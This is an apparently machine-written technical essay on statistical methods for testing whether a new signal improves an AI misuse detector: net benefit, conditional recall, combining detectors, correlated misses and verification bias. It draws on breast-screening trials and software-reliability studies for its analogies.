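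*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) responded that Vickers and colleagues had misused DeLong's test, and that AUC itself was not at fault. The simulations compared the models on the same patients used to fit them. A developer can trust the comparison much more if both detectors are fully trained first and then compared on fresh conversations. Whichever test the developer chooses, a significant result shows only that the signal carries new information. Vickers and colleagues would then examine the size of the change in AUC, and then the effect on decisions.

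Medical researchers still use the criticised measures. Wong and Tse (2021), in *Circulating Biomarkers for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction in Patients With Cardiovascular Disease*, present the NRI and IDI as alternatives to AUC without mentioning the problem of useless markers. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Galectin-9, FABP4 and pentraxin-3 are associated with myocardial dysfunction*, measured three blood proteins in 219 women having chemotherapy for breast cancer, 66 of whom developed heart damage. Adding the proteins to a model of clinical factors raised AUC from 0.642 to 0.872, a significant increase on DeLong's test. The paper also reports an IDI of 0.184 and a category-free NRI of 0.57.

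An NRI of 0.57 is hard to interpret. Kerr and colleagues constructed examples in which a marker had a category-free NRI of 0.622 whether the old model was useless, with an AUC of 0.5, or excellent, with an AUC of 0.99. The rise in AUC is large, but much of it is probably due to the weak clinical model. The three proteins alone had an AUC of 0.880, so the clinical factors seem to have contributed nothing. The clinical model also left out the heart scans and troponin tests done during treatment, which doctors already use to look for this damage. Ma and colleagues could hardly have included them, since those results defined which patients counted as having it.

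### AUC at one false alarm in a thousand

AUC also suits misuse detectors poorly because it gives little weight to the low false-positive rates an operator may need. An operator who can accept false alarms on 0.1% of benign conversations uses only the leftmost thousandth of the ROC curve. Suppose a new signal raises recall from 90% to 96% throughout that strip and nowhere else. The strip is 0.001 wide and the curve rises by 0.06, so AUC increases by at most 0.00006. A paper that gave AUC to three decimal places would probably show no change. By contrast, raising recall from 99.0% to 99.1% at every false-positive rate above 10% would add 0.0009, fifteen times as much, but would not help an operator who would never flag a tenth of benign conversations.

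An alternative is to report recall at the false-positive rate the operator has chosen, as in the comparison of cases A and B at 1,400 false alarms, but this measure is noisy. With 10,000 benign test conversations and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on only the ten or so highest-scoring conversations, and a different sample could shift it noticeably.

An earlier Anthropic study, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used a compromise. They considered ordinary AUC unreliable at low false-positive rates and recall at a single rate too noisy, so they measured the area under the ROC curve with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, from 0.1% to 10%. If we divide that area by the width of the range, it becomes an average recall:

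log-scaled AUC = [1 / ln(b/a)] × ∫ (recall at f) / f df, from f = a to f = b

where f is the false-positive rate and a and b are the ends of the range. Each tenfold increase in the false-positive rate now counts equally. Over a range from 0.01% to 1%, the improvement from 90% to 96% below 0.1% would raise the log-scaled AUC by 0.03, or 500 times as much as it raises ordinary AUC.

Over the range in the Anthropic study, however, the same improvement would add nothing, because it occurs entirely at false-positive rates below 0.1%. That range may have suited the study's data, since many of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous and the researchers expected false alarms to be much less common in ordinary use. An operator who adopts the measure should choose a range around its own false-positive budget, but the average will still include recall at thresholds the operator won't use. The log-scaled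 AUC is more useful for choosing between designs during development than for deciding whether to add a signal.

### Net benefit

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate can show which arrangement is best for a given number of false alarms. It can't show whether a larger number would be worth accepting. For that, the operator has to say how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed attack, and net benefit makes the comparison explicit. Kerr and colleagues define it for a medical treatment as the benefit to people who need the treatment and get it, minus the harm to people who get it unnecessarily. If we count in units of one attack caught, the equivalent for a detector is

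net benefit = attacks caught − (false alarms / w)

where w is the exchange rate, the number of false alarms that would cancel out the value of catching one attack. Medical papers usually divide the result by the number of patients. Dividing by the number of attacks instead gives a standardized version with a maximum of 1.

Suppose the operator sets w at 20. The primary detector catches 900 attacks with 1,000 false alarms, for a net benefit of 900 − 1,000/20, or 850 attacks. The table shows the change from that starting point, and the corresponding changes if w were 10 or 50.

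| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms | Change in net benefit, w = 10 | Change, w = 20 | Change, w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: new signal added | 910 | 1,400 | −30 | −10 | +2 |
| Primary detector, lower threshold | 925 | 1,400 | −15 | +5 | +17 |
| Case B: new signal added | 960 | 1,400 | +20 | +40 | +52 |

At an exchange rate of w = 20, case B gains the equivalent of 40 attacks, lowering the threshold gains 5, and case A loses 10. All three produce 1,400 false alarms, so their order is the same at every exchange rate. The 400 extra false alarms are worth accepting if w is higher than the number of extra false alarms per extra attack caught, which is 6.7 in case B, 16 with the lower threshold and 40 in case A.

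An exchange rate also implies that a conversation is worth flagging if its probability of being an attack is above 1/(1 + w). Cook's 2018 review gives the example of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. One suggestion was to start treatment at a 7.5% risk of cardiovascular disease, which implies that failing to treat someone who needs the drug is about 12 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't. With w at 20, an operator should flag any conversation with more than a 4.8% chance of being an attack. Of the extra conversations flagged in the example, 2.4% are attacks in case A, 5.9% with the lower threshold and 13% in case B, so the extra flags are worthwhile only in the last two.

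People who disagree about the exchange rate can use a decision curve, which plots the net benefit of each option over a range of threshold probabilities. Medical researchers normally include treating everyone and treating no one as options. If one model has the highest net benefit across the range that people consider reasonable, they don't have to settle the disagreement. In Ma and colleagues' decision curve, their proteins increased net benefit at thresholds from about 10% to 50%.

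Kerr and colleagues show that a weighted NRI, in which the researcher chooses the value of each kind of correct decision, equals the change in net benefit. In the running example, setting w to 1,000 and dividing the change in net benefit by the number of attacks gives the ordinary NRI.

Net benefit depends on how common attacks are, as it should. If attacks were ten times rarer, the signal in case B would catch 6 more of them instead of 60, with the same 400 extra false alarms. At an exchange rate of 20, adding the signal would then be as harmful as missing 14 more attacks. A developer whose test set contains equal numbers of attacks and benign conversations therefore has to reweight the results to match real traffic before calculating net benefit.

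### Setting the exchange rate

In medicine, Cook says, statisticians should work with clinicians to decide whether a trade-off is appropriate, which depends on the treatment's effectiveness, cost and side effects. For a misuse detector, the company that runs it usually decides. The people harmed by missed attacks are mostly not the users harmed by false alarms, and neither group has much direct say. A single rate is also unlikely to suit every kind of misuse, since helping someone make a biological weapon is far worse than helping them write a spam email.

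Companies can set an exchange rate between missed attacks and false alarms without stating it. Kramár and colleagues, in the Google study described earlier, gave the false-positive rate ten times the weight of the miss rate. With 1,000 benign conversations for every attack, as in the running example, one missed attack then counts as much as 100 false alarms. With 10,000 benign conversations per attack, it counts as much as 1,000. An operator who wants a constant exchange rate has to change the weights as the estimated frequency of attacks changes.

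The exchange rate w also depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose that w is 20 when the system blocks flagged conversations automatically, so stopping an attack is a gain of 20 units and blocking a harmless conversation is a loss of 1. The operator then switches to human review. Suppose each review means a loss of 0.1 units in staff time and privacy, and reviewers stop 80% of the flagged attacks but wrongly block 5% of the flagged harmless conversations. A false alarm is now a loss of 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 units and flagging an attack is a gain of 0.8 × 20 − 0.1 = 15.9, so w rises to 15.9 / 0.15 = 106. At that rate even case A improves on the primary detector as it stands, although lowering the threshold is still better.

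Human review that comes too late can also reduce the exchange rate. Suppose the reviewer sees the conversation only after the model has given the harmful answer, and the most the operator can do is ban the account, which is worth 2 units instead of 20. Flagging an attack then brings only 1.5 units, the exchange rate falls to 10, and only case B of the three options is worthwhile.

Both calculations assume that the operator can hire more reviewers when flags increase. If the team can read only 1,900 conversations, the number the primary detector flags now, every additional flag replaces another. The operator should then compare how many attacks are among the 1,900 conversations that each arrangement ranks as most suspicious.

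## How is a signal tested on the attacks the primary detector misses?

Conditional recall is the share of the primary detector's misses that the new signal flags. In the running example, it is 10% in case A and 60% in case B. To measure it, a developer removes every conversation the primary detector flags from a labelled dataset and scores the signal on the rest. Finding misses in unlabelled real traffic is a separate problem.

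The benign conversations in the remainder give a matching rate for false alarms:

conditional false-positive rate = benign conversations only the signal flags / benign conversations the primary detector leaves unflagged

In both cases the signal flags 400 of the 999,000 benign conversations that the primary detector leaves unflagged, a conditional false-positive rate of 0.04%.

If the operator flags whatever either detector flags, the overall rates follow directly. With R for the primary detector's recall and F for its false-positive rate,

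combined recall = R + (1 − R) × conditional recall

combined false-positive rate = F + (1 − F) × conditional false-positive rate

In case B, combined recall is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 96%. If the primary detector already caught 99% of attacks, the same conditional recall would add only 0.6 percentage points.

Conditional recall means little without the false-positive rate. A coin toss used as the signal would flag half the misses and raise recall from 90% to 95%, a bigger rise than in case A, but it would also flag 499,500 more benign conversations. When the operator flags whatever either detector flags, adding a signal can't lower recall, and even a random signal raises it, so a rise in recall is not evidence that the signal works.

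A random signal flags attacks and benign conversations at the same rate. The signal in case A does far better, flagging the primary detector's misses 250 times as often as it flags the benign conversations around them. Lowering the primary detector's threshold is a more demanding baseline than a random signal, because it catches 25 of the 100 misses for the same 400 false alarms. At that number of false alarms, a new signal in this example needs a conditional recall above 25% to be better than lowering the threshold.

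### Misses at different thresholds

The primary detector's threshold determines which attacks it misses, so a signal's conditional recall changes with that threshold. Suppose that at a higher threshold the primary detector would catch 860 attacks, missing 40 more than before, and flag 600 benign conversations. Assume the signal flags those 40 at the same rate as the other attacks the primary detector catches, about 66% in case A and 60% in case B.

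| Primary detector's threshold | Attacks it misses | Benign conversations it flags | Conditional recall, case A | Conditional recall, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So high that it flags nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Higher | 140 | 600 | 26% | 60% |
| Current | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 60% |
| Lower | 75 | 1,400 | 0–13% | 47–80% |

The ranges in the last row depend on how many of the signal's catches the lower threshold would have caught anyway. In case A, a developer could make the signal look more than twice as useful by testing it against a primary detector with a stricter threshold than the operator uses. In the extreme case, the primary detector flags nothing and conditional recall equals standalone recall. Results at several thresholds above and below the current one would expose this, and the operator could also use them to judge whether the signal would still be worth having if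 the threshold later moved.

Each row should include the number of misses it is based on. With 100 misses, a conditional recall of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%. If the primary detector had a recall of 99%, a test set of 1,000 attacks would contain only ten misses, and the estimate would be nearly useless.

### Either, both, or one joint score

So far, the operator has flagged whatever either detector flags. The operator could instead flag only what both detectors flag, or combine their scores in an ensemble.

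Either way of combining yes-or-no results reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Macaskill, Walter and colleagues (2002), in *Assessing the gain in diagnostic performance when combining two diagnostic tests*, therefore compare a combination with one of its components using two likelihood ratios. The positive ratio is recall divided by the false-positive rate, and higher is better. The negative ratio is the miss rate divided by the share of benign conversations left unflagged, and lower is better.

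| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms | Positive ratio | Negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary detector as it stands | 900 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.100 |
| Case A, both must flag | 590 | 100 | 5,900 | 0.410 |
| Case B, both must flag | 540 | 100 | 5,400 | 0.460 |
| Case A, either flags | 910 | 1,400 | 650 | 0.090 |
| Case B, either flags | 960 | 1,400 | 686 | 0.040 |
| Primary detector, lower threshold | 925 | 1,400 | 661 | 0.075 |

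Every other row is better than the primary detector as it stands on one ratio and worse on the other. When neither test is better on both ratios, Macaskill and colleagues compare the expected numbers of extra true and false positives, using Pap smears and HPV tests as an example. Here, that means 10 or 60 more attacks caught for 400 more false alarms. Compared with the lower threshold, however, the either-flags row is better on both ratios in case B and worse on both in case A.

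Requiring both detectors to flag a conversation can't recover any of the primary detector's misses unless the operator also lowers the primary detector's threshold. People usually adopt this rule to cut false alarms. *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer* gives the example of the PSA blood test, for which researchers sought extra markers to improve specificity, the share of healthy men the test correctly clears. A cascade also flags a conversation only if it scores high at both stages. In their earlier study, Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade with a low-compute first stage sometimes did slightly better than its high-compute second stage alone. They think the two models' errors were largely unrelated, so the weaker model screened out many of the stronger one's false alarms and few of its correct detections. They add that this gain on a fixed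 test set may not hold against attackers.

In theory, the ensemble is the best option. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, prove that no other way of combining a set of markers has a higher ROC curve at any point than the risk score, which is the probability of disease given all the markers together. For two detectors with scores s1 and s2, the risk score is the probability that a conversation with those scores is an attack. By Bayes' rule,

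odds of attack = (attacks / benign conversations) × [P(s1, s2 | attack) / P(s1, s2 | benign)]

The first factor is the same for every conversation, so the second determines the ranking. The proof draws on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics. An operator who allows a fixed number of false alarms catches the most attacks by first flagging the pairs of scores with the most attacks per false alarm. Any other choice replaces some of those pairs with ones that have a worse ratio. The operator doesn't have to decide how many false alarms are worth one missed attack, and the ranking doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

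We can see this in case A by using only the yes-or-no verdicts.

| Flagged by | Attacks | Benign conversations | Attacks per benign conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 590 | 100 | 5.9 |
| Primary detector only | 310 | 900 | 0.34 |
| New signal only | 10 | 400 | 0.025 |
| Neither | 90 | 998,600 | 0.00009 |

An operator who can tolerate 100 false alarms should flag only the top row, which is the both-must-flag rule. If the limit is 1,000, the best choice is to flag the top two rows, which is the same as using the primary detector alone. If it is 1,400, the best choice is to flag the top three rows, which is the either-flags rule. When the operator has only verdicts, these rules are different thresholds on a single risk score.

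The underlying scores allow finer choices. McIntosh and Pepe's result covers every rule based on the two scores, including rules that ignore one of them, so at 1,400 false alarms the true risk score in case A would catch at least the 925 attacks that the lower threshold catches. Adding a poor signal therefore can't do any harm if the true risk is known, but the developer has to estimate it from data. McIntosh and Pepe recommend regression methods for yes-or-no outcomes, such as logistic regression, and say that these give appropriate weights "at least in large samples". With few attacks to learn from, the fitted weights will be partly noise. Regression also fits the whole range of scores, while an operator with a false-positive rate of 0.1% only cares about the highest ones. In *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, Meisner, Carone and colleagues instead look for the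 combination with the highest recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

An idealised example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Suppose each detector's scores for benign conversations are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Attack scores have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation, and the two detectors' scores are unrelated within each group. The operator sets every rule to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The last column adds an attack family that the primary detector scores like benign conversations and the new signal scores like any other attack.

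| Rule | Recall on ordinary attacks | Recall on the family the primary detector can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Primary detector alone | 46% | 0.1% |
| Either flags | 62% | 39% |
| Both must flag | 76% | 3% |
| Sum of the two scores | 88% | 17% |

For ordinary attacks, adding the scores gives the same ranking as the true risk and catches far more attacks than the either-flags rule. For the hidden family, the either-flags rule catches more than twice as many as adding the scores, because a low score from the primary detector can't cancel a high one from the signal. This is consistent with McIntosh and Pepe, since a risk score fitted to data that included enough of the hidden family would assign high risk based on a very high signal score alone. But a developer often has few or no examples of such a family, and may reasonably accept lower overall recall to keep a rule that flags on one strong score.

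### The matched comparison, step by step

Whatever rule the operator prefers, its rival is the primary detector with its threshold lowered to the same false-positive rate. A fair comparison goes like this:

1. Fix the false-positive budget, and the unit it applies to, before looking at any results.
2. On one sample of benign traffic, set the thresholds of the combined system so that it uses the whole budget. If there are several thresholds, use development data to decide how to divide the budget between them.
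3. On the same sample, lower the primary detector's threshold until it also uses the whole budget.
4. Run both arrangements on new attacks and new benign conversations, without adjusting anything.
5. Check that the two false-positive rates still match, and then count the attacks that each arrangement catches and the other misses.
6. Repeat the comparison at a few other budgets.

The primary detector may already use the whole false-alarm budget. If the operator can't go above 1,000 false alarms, they have to raise the primary detector's threshold to make room for the signal. At the higher threshold described above, the primary detector catches 860 attacks with 600 false alarms. If those 600 include the 100 benign conversations that both detectors flag, adding the signal brings the total to 1,000. In case B, the signal catches 84 of the 140 attacks now missed, so the combination catches 944,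 compared with 900 for the primary detector alone. In case A, the signal catches 36 of them and the combination catches 896, so that signal is the wrong choice at this budget too.

The fifth step helps in judging whether a difference could be due to chance. Attacks that both arrangements catch, or both miss, don't help show which is better. In case B, the new signal catches 60 of the original misses and the lower threshold catches 25. Suppose 15 attacks are in both groups. The comparison then depends on the 55 attacks that only one arrangement catches, of which the combination catches 45 and the lower threshold 10. The difference of 35 has a 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 49, if we treat the attacks as independent. With a test set a tenth the size, the counts would be about 5 and 1, which are too small to support a conclusion.

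### Three trials in breast screening

Doctors have tested additions this way on a large scale in breast cancer screening. The primary detector is mammography, an X-ray of the breast, which is worse at finding tumours in dense breast tissue. Researchers have tried adding ultrasound, MRI and other kinds of imaging.

*Combined screening with ultrasound and mammography vs mammography alone* (2008) reports on the American trial ACRIN 6666, in which all 2,809 women had both a mammogram and an ultrasound scan, in random order. The women had dense breast tissue and an elevated risk of cancer. The radiologist who read one test did not know the result of the other. The researchers used biopsies and a year of follow-up to establish who had cancer, and could do so for 2,637 of the women.

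Forty of the people screened with both mammography and ultrasound had cancer. Both tests found 8 of the cancers, mammography alone found 12, ultrasound alone found 12, and both missed 8. Each test therefore had a recall of 50%. Ultrasound found 12 of the 20 cancers that mammography missed, a conditional recall of 60%, but only 8 of the 20 that mammography caught. With only 20 misses, the confidence interval for the conditional recall runs from 36% to 81%, so whether ultrasound found a cancer may have been unrelated to whether mammography did.

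The combined screening found 31 cancers rather than the 32 those figures imply, presumably because an investigator looked at both sets of images together before making the final decision. The false-positive rate was 4.4% for mammography, 8.1% for ultrasound and 10.4% for the two together, according to Medical Xpress' *Adding ultrasound to mammography may improve breast cancer detection in high-risk women* (2008). Ultrasound's conditional false-positive rate was therefore about 6.3%, and adding it produced about 14 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

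The rise in AUC from 0.78 to 0.91 when ultrasound was added suggests that radiologists would not have found the same cancers by reading mammograms less strictly. A later reanalysis of the same round of screening used a looser definition of a positive result, which allows a rough version of the matched comparison. Under that definition, mammography alone raised a false alarm for 10.9% of the women without cancer, slightly more than the two tests together under the strict definition, but it still found only 20 cancers. The match is imperfect because the reanalysis counted 36 cancers rather than 40, but lowering mammography's threshold seems to have added only false alarms, while ultrasound added detections that mammography could not have made at any reasonable threshold.

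The Dutch DENSE trial, reported by Bakker, de Lange and colleagues in *Supplemental MRI Screening for Women with Extremely Dense Breast Tissue* (2019), tested MRI only on women with a normal mammogram. It randomly chose 8,061 of 40,373 such women, all with extremely dense breast tissue, to be offered a scan. It then counted interval cancers, those diagnosed before the next routine screening two years later. There were 5.0 per 1,000 screenings in the group that had only mammography and 2.5 in the group offered MRI. Within the latter group, the rate was 0.8 among the 59% who accepted the offer and 4.9 among those who declined.

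MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 women scanned, and another 0.8 per 1,000 surfaced afterwards. If these two groups included every cancer mammography had missed, MRI's conditional recall would be 95%. But the scans prevented only about 4 interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the cancers MRI found would have stayed hidden for at least two years. A later mammogram might have caught some of those in time, and others might never have caused harm. MRI also raised 79.8 false alarms per 1,000 women scanned, or about 5 for each cancer found and 19 for each interval cancer prevented. The second ratio is more useful for deciding whether to offer the scan.

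An operator could copy this design by applying a new signal to a random half of accounts and comparing the harm that later came to light in each half. The operator would then not have to judge the signal by its own detections. The test would need a lot of traffic, since DENSE followed 40,000 women to observe roughly 180 interval cancers, and serious AI misuse that comes to light is probably much rarer.

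The British BRAID trial compared three supplemental imaging techniques with one another. It randomly allocated 9,361 women with dense breast tissue and a negative mammogram to one of the techniques or to no further imaging, and *Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* (Gilbert, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports the interim results.

| Technique | Women scanned | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
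|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviated MRI | 2,130 | 37 | 17.4 |
| Automated ultrasound | 2,141 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Contrast-enhanced mammography | 2,035 | 39 | 19.2 |

Conditional recall can't be calculated for any of the techniques because nobody knows how many cancers mammography had missed in these women. But random allocation should have given each group about the same rate of missed cancers, so the ratio between two techniques' detection rates estimates the ratio between their conditional recalls. MRI's detection rate was about four times that of ultrasound (p = 0.047). Developers could compare two candidate signals in the same way, and with less effort, because both signals can score the same unflagged conversations. They would still have to match the signals' false-positive rates first. Signals with similar detection rates may still differ in other drawbacks. Contrast-enhanced mammography did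 about as well as MRI, but 24 women reacted to the iodine-based dye, one severely.

BRAID also casts doubt on the 60% conditional recall of ultrasound in ACRIN 6666. If MRI finds four times as many of mammography's misses as ultrasound does, ultrasound can't find more than about a quarter of them. The trials differed in the women they recruited and in how they performed the ultrasound, but the main reason for the discrepancy is probably that ACRIN 6666 counted only cancers found by one of its two tests or during a year of follow-up. When 612 of its participants had an MRI scan two years later, the scans found nine cancers that mammography and ultrasound had both just missed. Conditional recall is always measured against known misses, so it falls when a better search finds more misses.

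### Why detectors miss the same attacks

If two detectors each catch 90% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, the second will catch 90% of what the first misses. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Engineers once hoped that the teams' mistakes would also be unrelated.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independent work isn't enough. Their argument carries over directly to detectors. Imagine all the detectors that a given development process might produce, and let the difficulty of an attack, θ, be the share of them that miss it. Two detectors drawn at random from this population will both miss that attack with probability θ². The chance that both miss an attack chosen at random is the average of θ² over all attacks. Since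 the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance,

P(both miss) = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average miss rate. Independence would give p² alone. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every attack is equally difficult, so in practice the detectors will share more misses than independence predicts. Dividing by p gives the chance that the second detector misses an attack the first has missed:

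P(second misses | first misses) = p + (variance of θ) / p

Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and detectors miss them 2% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and detectors miss them 82% of the time. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10%, the same as the primary detector's. The variance of the miss rate θ across attacks is 0.0576, so the second detector misses 0.1 + 0.0576/0.1, or about 68%, of the attacks the first one missed. Its conditional recall is therefore about 32%, compared with 90% on all attacks.

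Out of 1,000 attacks, the first detector misses 18 easy ones and 82 hard ones. The second catches nearly all of the 18 but only about 15 of the 82. A third detector from the same process would catch 18% of what the first two missed, because almost everything left is hard. All three together would miss 5.5% of attacks, compared with 0.1% if their misses were independent.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random test cases and compared its output with a reference program's. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than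 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce if failures were independent.

Many of the shared failures came from the same misunderstandings. Four programmers, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. About half of the faults in the experiment involved more than one program.

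The published failure counts also show that standalone performance can be a poor guide to which version to add. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936 times, including every time version 8 did, so it would have corrected none of version 8's failures. Version 22 was the least reliable of the 27, with 9,656 failures, yet it gave the right answer in 287 of the 323 cases where version 8 was wrong, which is a conditional recall of 89% in the terms used here.

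A second version can be useful even if it shares some failures with the first. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that voting systems made from three of Knight and Leveson's programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some were worse than some single programs. They also describe an experiment in which a backup version prevented about 70% of the main version's failures. Extra versions were expensive then. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with producing many versions from one specification, now that language models write code cheaply. Lowering the cost of each version doesn't reduce the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, however.

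What can help is a different development process, for which different attacks are hard. Littlewood and colleagues describe an extension of the model by Littlewood and Miller, in which each process has its own difficulty function:

P(both miss) = pA × pB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance can also be negative. If the new signal also missed 10% of attacks, but the attacks that were hard for it were among those that are easy for the primary detector, its conditional recall would be 96%, compared with 90% under independence. Even a signal that is weak on its own can help. One that catches 60% of both easy and hard attacks has a conditional recall of 60%, as in case B, so it catches almost twice as many of the primary detector's misses as a second detector with 90% recall and the same blind spots. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, where two inferior methods can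 make a better pair than the two best ones if their weaknesses differ enough.

This gives some reason to prefer signals that use different evidence, such as account history, over another classifier trained on the same text, but only when choosing what to test first. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even systems built on different physical principles, such as aircraft instruments that measure speed in different ways, may share design faults because their designers may find the same situations hard. Nobody can observe a new system's difficulty functions either, because that would take many independently built versions.

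Benign conversations vary in difficulty too. If the two detectors' false alarms were independent, the primary detector would already have flagged 0.1% of the new signal's 500 false alarms, or less than one conversation. In the running example it had flagged 100 of them. Harmless questions about security or disease could easily produce that much overlap. Compared with what independence would predict, the either-flags rule then raises fewer false alarms in total, because the primary detector had already raised those 100, and the both-must-flag rule removes fewer. Assuming independence would therefore give the wrong numbers for both misses and false alarms, so a developer needs to count how often the detectors agree on attacks and, separately, on benign conversations.

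## How can missed attacks be counted when nobody has labelled them?

The comparisons so far used conversations already labelled as attacks or benign. In live traffic, reviewers usually read only the conversations that the primary detector flags. They learn how many flags are correct, but not how many attacks remain in the unflagged conversations.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations finds few missed attacks, because attacks are so rare. In the running example, only 100 of the 999,100 unflagged conversations are attacks, so a sample of 5,000 contains 0.5 attacks on average, and about 61% of such samples contain none. Reading the conversations that only the new signal flags is far more productive. In case B, 60 of these 460 conversations are attacks. But the operator learns nothing from them about the other 40 attacks, which neither detector flagged.

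Finding no attacks in the random sample sets only a very loose upper limit on the number of misses. If about 600 of the unflagged conversations were attacks, a sample of 5,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The operator can therefore be 95% confident only that there are fewer than about 600 misses, so the primary detector's recall could be as low as 60%.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) studies filters that choose which documents people will review, as in legal discovery. It proves that labels from the selected documents, however many there are, can't put a useful limit on how many the filter missed, so reviewers also have to read some unflagged items. Suppose the filter excludes N₀ items and in fact misses nothing. To rule out m or more misses, any valid method has to inspect a number of excluded items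 roughly proportional to N₀/m. For a simple random sample and 95% confidence, the number is about 3 × N₀/m, so ruling out 100 or more misses in the running example would take about 30,000 readings.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when only patients with a positive test get a biopsy or other definitive check. They call the resulting error "verification bias". *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

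*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Share of biopsies with cancer | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
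| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7% | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. The last column applies the standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It assumes that cancer is as common among the unchecked patients as among the checked patients with the same scan result. The scan then finds 67 of about 117 cancers, a recall of only 57%. The false-positive rate also changes, from 42% to 9%. For a detector, the formula is

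corrected recall = F × a / (F × a + U × b)

where F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, and a and b are the shares of attacks among those that reviewers read in each group.

The correction is very sensitive to b. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected recall would have been 87%, and if they had found none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a study that reported a corrected recall of 100% for a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The researchers had checked 122 of 435 women and found no cases that the test had missed, but finding just one would have reduced the figure to 70%.

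This problem is worse in misuse detection because attacks are so rare. With the random sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations, the corrected recall can't equal the true figure of 90%, because it is 100% if reviewers find no attacks, 82% if they find one and 69% if they find two.

The correction also requires that nothing except the detector's verdict influences which conversations people review. Suppose reviewers read 200 unflagged conversations that somebody had reported, instead of a random sample, and 10 were attacks. The formula would apply that 5% rate to all 999,100 unflagged conversations and estimate almost 50,000 misses. An operator can count the 10 as known misses but can't use them to estimate the total.

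### Comparing detectors without a total

Fortunately, the operator can decide whether to add the signal without knowing how many attacks both detectors miss. Suppose reviewers read everything that either detector flags, which in case B is 1,900 + 460 = 2,360 conversations. They find that the primary detector caught 900 attacks and that the two together caught 960. Each recall is one of these numbers divided by the unknown total, and the total cancels when we compare them:

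combined recall / primary recall = 960 / 900 = 1.067

Reviewers would also count the 400 extra false alarms in the same reading, and the two counts are enough to calculate the change in net benefit. To include the lower threshold in the comparison, they would also read the 425 conversations just below the current threshold. The whole matched comparison would take fewer than 2,800 readings, compared with the 30,000 needed to rule out 100 misses.

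The operator can't calculate conditional recall from these readings. If the only known misses are those the new signal found, its conditional recall will appear to be 100% in both cases, with 10 out of 10 found in case A and 60 out of 60 in case B. The primary detector's recall will also appear too high, at 98.9% in case A and 93.8% in case B, when it is really 90%. *Reducing decision errors in the paired comparison of the diagnostic accuracy* describes the same distortion in trials that compare two screening tests. The missing cases make both tests look more sensitive than they are, and can make the difference between their AUCs look larger or smaller than it is.

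### Reading some conversations more than others

An operator who wants to estimate the total number of missed attacks can improve on a simple random sample by reading more of the conversations that are likely to be attacks. In a stratified audit, the operator divides the unflagged conversations into groups, or strata, and reads a random sample from each. The operator then weights each attack found by the inverse of its chance of being read. For example, if reviewers read one in ten conversations from a stratum, each attack they find there counts as ten.

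Here is one way to divide 5,000 readings in case B, with invented numbers for the middle stratum.

| Stratum | Conversations | Attacks | Read | Weight | Attacks found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New signal flags it | 460 | 60 | 460 | 1 | 60 |
| Fairly high score from either detector | 20,000 | 30 | 2,000 | 10 | 3 |
| Everything else | 978,640 | 10 | 2,540 | 385 | 0.026 |

Multiplying each stratum's weight by the average number of attacks found there gives 60 + 30 + 10, the correct total of 100. The standard error is about 64, compared with 141 for a simple random sample of the same size. The estimate would be right on average even if the detectors' scores were useless. The scores only divide up the population, and the result is valid because the sampling within each stratum is random, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains for an AI model's reported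 confidence.

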